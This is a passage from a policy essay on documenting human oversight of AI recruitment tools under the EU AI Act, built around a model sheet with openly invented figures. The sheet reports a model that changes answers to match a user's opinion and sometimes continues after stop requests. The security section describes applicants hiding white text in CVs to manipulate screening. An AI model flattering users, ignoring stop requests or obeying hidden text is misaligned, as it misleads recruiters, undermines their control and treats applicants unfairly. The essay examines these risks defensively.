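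Some of the suggestions are not safe to follow without testing. The checklist includes a question about showing several alternative outputs instead of a single prediction to reduce over-reliance, but the ranked lists that Spitzer and colleagues tested seemed to increase it. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users, which they name as a next step.

Harmonised standards would carry more weight than either document, but the only one so far, EN 18286:2026, does not cover oversight. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. A company could therefore comply fully and still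 sell a tool whose scores recruiters cannot question.

Work on oversight began in a draft called prEN 18229-1, which originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA still described it that way in December 2025. The standards committee has since split it into three parts, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed all three as under development in July. Part 1 now covers only logging. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists 28 May 2026 as the date it went out for comment and 30 May 2027 as its publication date. Part 2 covers transparency.

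Part 3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The table of contents lists clauses on how fast a person must be able to react, on overload, and on separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, and it matters a lot how demanding the final version of that clause is.

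Until the Official Journal cites a standard on oversight, Annex IV requires the company to describe in detail how it provides for human oversight. The model's documentation would then be part of the evidence for that description.

### A model sheet for the recruitment tool

The sheet below was created for the recruitment example, and its figures are invented. No law, agency or standards body prescribes it. The model provider would fill it in and give it to the software company. It has two entries for interpreting the output because a confidence figure and a reasoning summary can mislead the recruiter in different ways.

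| Ability in Article 14(4) | Design choice | Fact to state | How the provider measured it | Conditions | What requires an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand capacities and limitations | Languages in the training data | 89% of judgments on English CVs are right; no figure for Polish | 4,000 yes/no judgments on CV-style texts, labelled by people | Up to 1,500 words, one requirement per request | New model version, or a confirmed report of a weakness |
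| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Post-training on human approval | The user's opinion changes 7% of answers | 1,000 CVs, each judged with a favourable and an unfavourable note | User gives the opinion once, before the question | New version, or further training on user ratings |
| (c) Interpret the output: confidence | Post-training that rewards justified confidence | 95% right at a stated confidence of 90% or more, 70% right below that | The same 4,000 judgments | English text, default reasoning setting | New version, or a new default setting |
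| (c) Interpret the output: reasoning | Customers receive a summary of the trace | The summary names the deciding line in 20% of cases | 500 CVs in which one added line changed the answer | Default summary setting | New version, or a new way of summarising |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Training to follow the latest instruction | 6% of runs keep using a requirement that the user has changed | 500 simulated runs, with a change halfway | Up to 50 steps, no memory between runs | New version, or added memory |
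| (e) Intervene or interrupt | Training to obey signed stop requests; web search runs on the provider's servers | 1% of runs continue; a search in progress finishes first | 1,000 runs, with a stop request at a random point | Signature check on, up to 50 steps | New version, or a new tool on the provider's servers |

The entry on Polish is useful even without a figure, because the software company learns from it that the provider has not tested Polish CVs and that the company has to test them itself. A sheet that gave the 89% figure without mentioning the language would be worse than no sheet.

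The entries for (d) and (e) matter mainly if the tool is an agent. The company's own program can handle most corrections and stops, but it can't stop a search on the provider's servers, so the company needs to know about this limit.

A provider would not have to run such tests separately for every customer. Annex III covers eight areas, and a large provider that expects companies to use its model in them could prepare one set of test texts for each area. It could then give the same sheet to every company that builds a recruitment tool, for example.

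### From a test result to the recruiter's working rule

The calibration entry shows how the sheet would affect the recruiter's work. The provider has found that 95% of the model's judgments are right when it states a confidence of 90% or more. The software company wants to leave those judgments unmarked and have the recruiter check the rest. It first tests the whole tool on 400 old applications, 320 in English and 80 in Polish. Each application is judged against five requirements, so there are 2,000 judgments to label, which takes about 33 hours at a minute per judgment.

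| Language of the CV | Stated confidence | Judgments | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% or more | 1,300 | 1,249 (96%) |
| English | Below 90% | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Polish | 90% or more | 300 | 255 (85%) |
| Polish | Below 90% | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The English results are close to the provider's. On Polish CVs, 15% of the confident judgments are wrong, nearly four times the English rate. The company decides to have the tool mark every judgment on a Polish CV, whatever its confidence.

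The technical documentation contains the full table, the method, the provider's entry for comparison, and the reason for treating Polish differently. The instructions for use need only a few sentences, from which the employer learns that about 4 in 100 unmarked judgments on English CVs are wrong, that the tool's confidence is unreliable for Polish, and that the tool normally marks about 19% of judgments on English CVs, so a sudden drop would be noticeable.

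The recruiter's rule is to compare every marked judgment with the CV before she rejects anyone, and to change a judgment only if she can point to a passage that supports the change.

Suppose the planner job attracts 240 applications in English and 60 in Polish. The tool marks 225 English judgments and all 300 Polish ones. At 20 seconds each, checking them takes her just under three hours. If the tool didn't mark every Polish judgment, she would check only 300 judgments in total, which would take an hour and 40 minutes, but about 34 more errors would reach her unmarked.

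Whether the extra 75 minutes help depends on how well she checks. The 225 additional judgments contain about 34 wrong ones and 191 right ones. If she corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 10% of the right ones, she fixes about 20 errors and adds about 19. If she corrects 80% and overturns 5%, she fixes about 27 and adds about 10. The rule therefore requires her to find a passage before she changes anything. The company should use planted errors to test whether recruiters follow the rule and whether it works.

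The 975 unmarked English judgments still contain about 38 errors. That is so few that a recruiter who checked all the unmarked judgments would probably introduce more errors than she corrected. But the instructions have to state that these errors exist, or she will assume that unmarked judgments are correct.

When the provider announces a new version, its existing calibration entry and the company's results no longer apply. The company runs the 2,000 labelled judgments through the new model. If 96% of the confident judgments on Polish CVs are now right, it can stop treating those CVs differently, which saves the recruiter 75 minutes. It must then change the screen, both documents and the working rule at the same time, because a recruiter with the old instructions would still expect a mark on every judgment about a Polish CV.

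### Trade secrets and security

A model provider may object that the sheet would help its competitors. This objection is unconvincing for the test results, because they reveal little about how to build the model and system cards already contain far more detail.

The trade-secret objection is stronger for the design choices. An entry such as "post-training on human approval" reveals little, because most developers do something of the kind, but a precise account of how a developer rewards justified confidence could help a competitor a lot. The provider can keep such an entry general without making the sheet much less useful, since the company acts on the measured fact. Punzi and colleagues accept that trade-secret restrictions may be proportionate, but warn that they leave downstream providers with less evidence to show compliance. The sheet loses little of this evidence as long as providers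 do not extend secrecy from methods to results.

Documentation can also create a security risk, because some facts help people manipulate the tool. Punzi and colleagues ask about "white-fonting", where an applicant hides white text on a white page for the software to read. If the documentation listed the hidden phrases that most often turn a rejection into an acceptance, and the list leaked, applicants would copy them into their CVs.

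The provider can state how often hidden text succeeds without disclosing the phrases that work, and it can give the sheet to customers in confidence. The trick is already well known, and the software company can counter it with ordinary code that shows the recruiter any text she would not see on the page. These points mostly answer the objection for a tool that only ranks applicants. The objection remains serious for agents, because the details a company needs to fix a gap in its barriers would also help an attacker exploit it. Such details are better sent privately to affected customers than included in a document that hundreds of companies keep on file.

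### Results that do not carry over

The provider's figures come from a model that receives clean text, but the recruiter uses a complete system. In the process that Punzi and colleagues describe, the software first extracts text from CVs with varied layouts. If it drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, the model never receives the applicant's last job. The model may then rate her as lacking planning experience with 97% confidence, even if it is well calibrated on clean text.

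The software company's instructions to the model, the wording of the requirements and the mix of applicants can also change the results. In the example, the provider's 95% figure was a good guide for English but a poor one for Polish. The objection is right that no figure about a model can replace a test of the system.

The sheet is still useful in three ways that a system test is not. A company can use it to compare models before building anything. The company can also use the listed test conditions to see where its own use differs from the provider's test and decide what to test first. Finally, some entries are not test results and apply to every customer, such as whether web searches run on the provider's servers.

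The company's own figures also have limits. With 300 confident judgments on Polish CVs, the true accuracy could easily be as low as 81% or as high as 89%, and the range is probably somewhat wider because the five judgments about each applicant come from the same CV. The instructions for use should state which jobs the company tested, because an employer that recruits nurses should not rely on results from warehouse jobs.

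### Documents that go out of date

Model providers sometimes replace a model within weeks, so its documentation may soon be out of date. Punzi and colleagues ask downstream providers how they ensure that the model provider's changes do not lead to inconsistent results, and an annual review would not be enough to ensure this.

The last column of the sheet is meant to deal with this by tying each entry to an event instead of a date. The software company can partly enforce this in its program. On every call, the program compares the model version that responded with the version on the sheet, and if they differ, it stops showing scores until someone has run the tests. The draft standard on logging supports this approach. It has a separate clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification, and it defines traceability partly as being able to verify from the logs that a system operated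 in conformity with the version placed on the market.

This check works for changes that come with a new version name. If a provider changes its filters, summaries or default settings under the same name, the check misses it, and the company has to rely on the provider to report the change or on indirect signs such as a sudden drop in marks. An agent that remembers earlier runs is a harder case because, as Nannini and colleagues warn, its behaviour can drift without any change by the provider. Outdated documents are a manageable problem for a ranking tool without memory if the provider reports its changes, but a written sheet for an agent with memory may be wrong within weeks even if everyone follows the rules.

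### Paper compliance

A company can have complete documentation even if its recruiter just clicks "approve" 300 times. Existing guidance does little to prevent this. AESIA's guide lists 32 documents, most of them manuals, lists of requirements and descriptions of procedures. The list includes manuals for the forced error mode, but no record of how many errors the staff caught.

Research on checking compliance can have the same weakness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. It separates controls, such as procedures and records, from tests that measure how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over and that a secure log exists. It includes calibration as a test, but lists it under accuracy. An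 assessor who followed this scheme for oversight could approve the recruitment tool without learning whether recruiters catch its errors.

The best way to make the documentation meaningful is to include results from tests that can be failed. Before a trial with planted errors, a company that makes recruitment software could write down the minimum share of errors that recruiters must correct and the maximum share of sound judgments they may overturn. If the recruiters missed either target, the company would have to change the tool and repeat the trial. These results would fit into the existing documentation, since Annex IV already requires dated and signed test reports. They would also make false statements riskier, because an invented figure is easier to expose than a vague assurance.

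This only partly solves the problem. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own products, so no outsider has to read the documents before a tool goes on sale. A provider can also plant easy errors, or test rested volunteers with plenty of time. Even an honest trial is weak evidence of how well oversight will work at an employer where one recruiter has an afternoon for 300 applications. To find out, the employer would have to run the forced error mode with its own staff at their normal pace, which the Act does not expressly require. An authority that doubted the documents could ask for such a run and count the planted errors that the staff miss.
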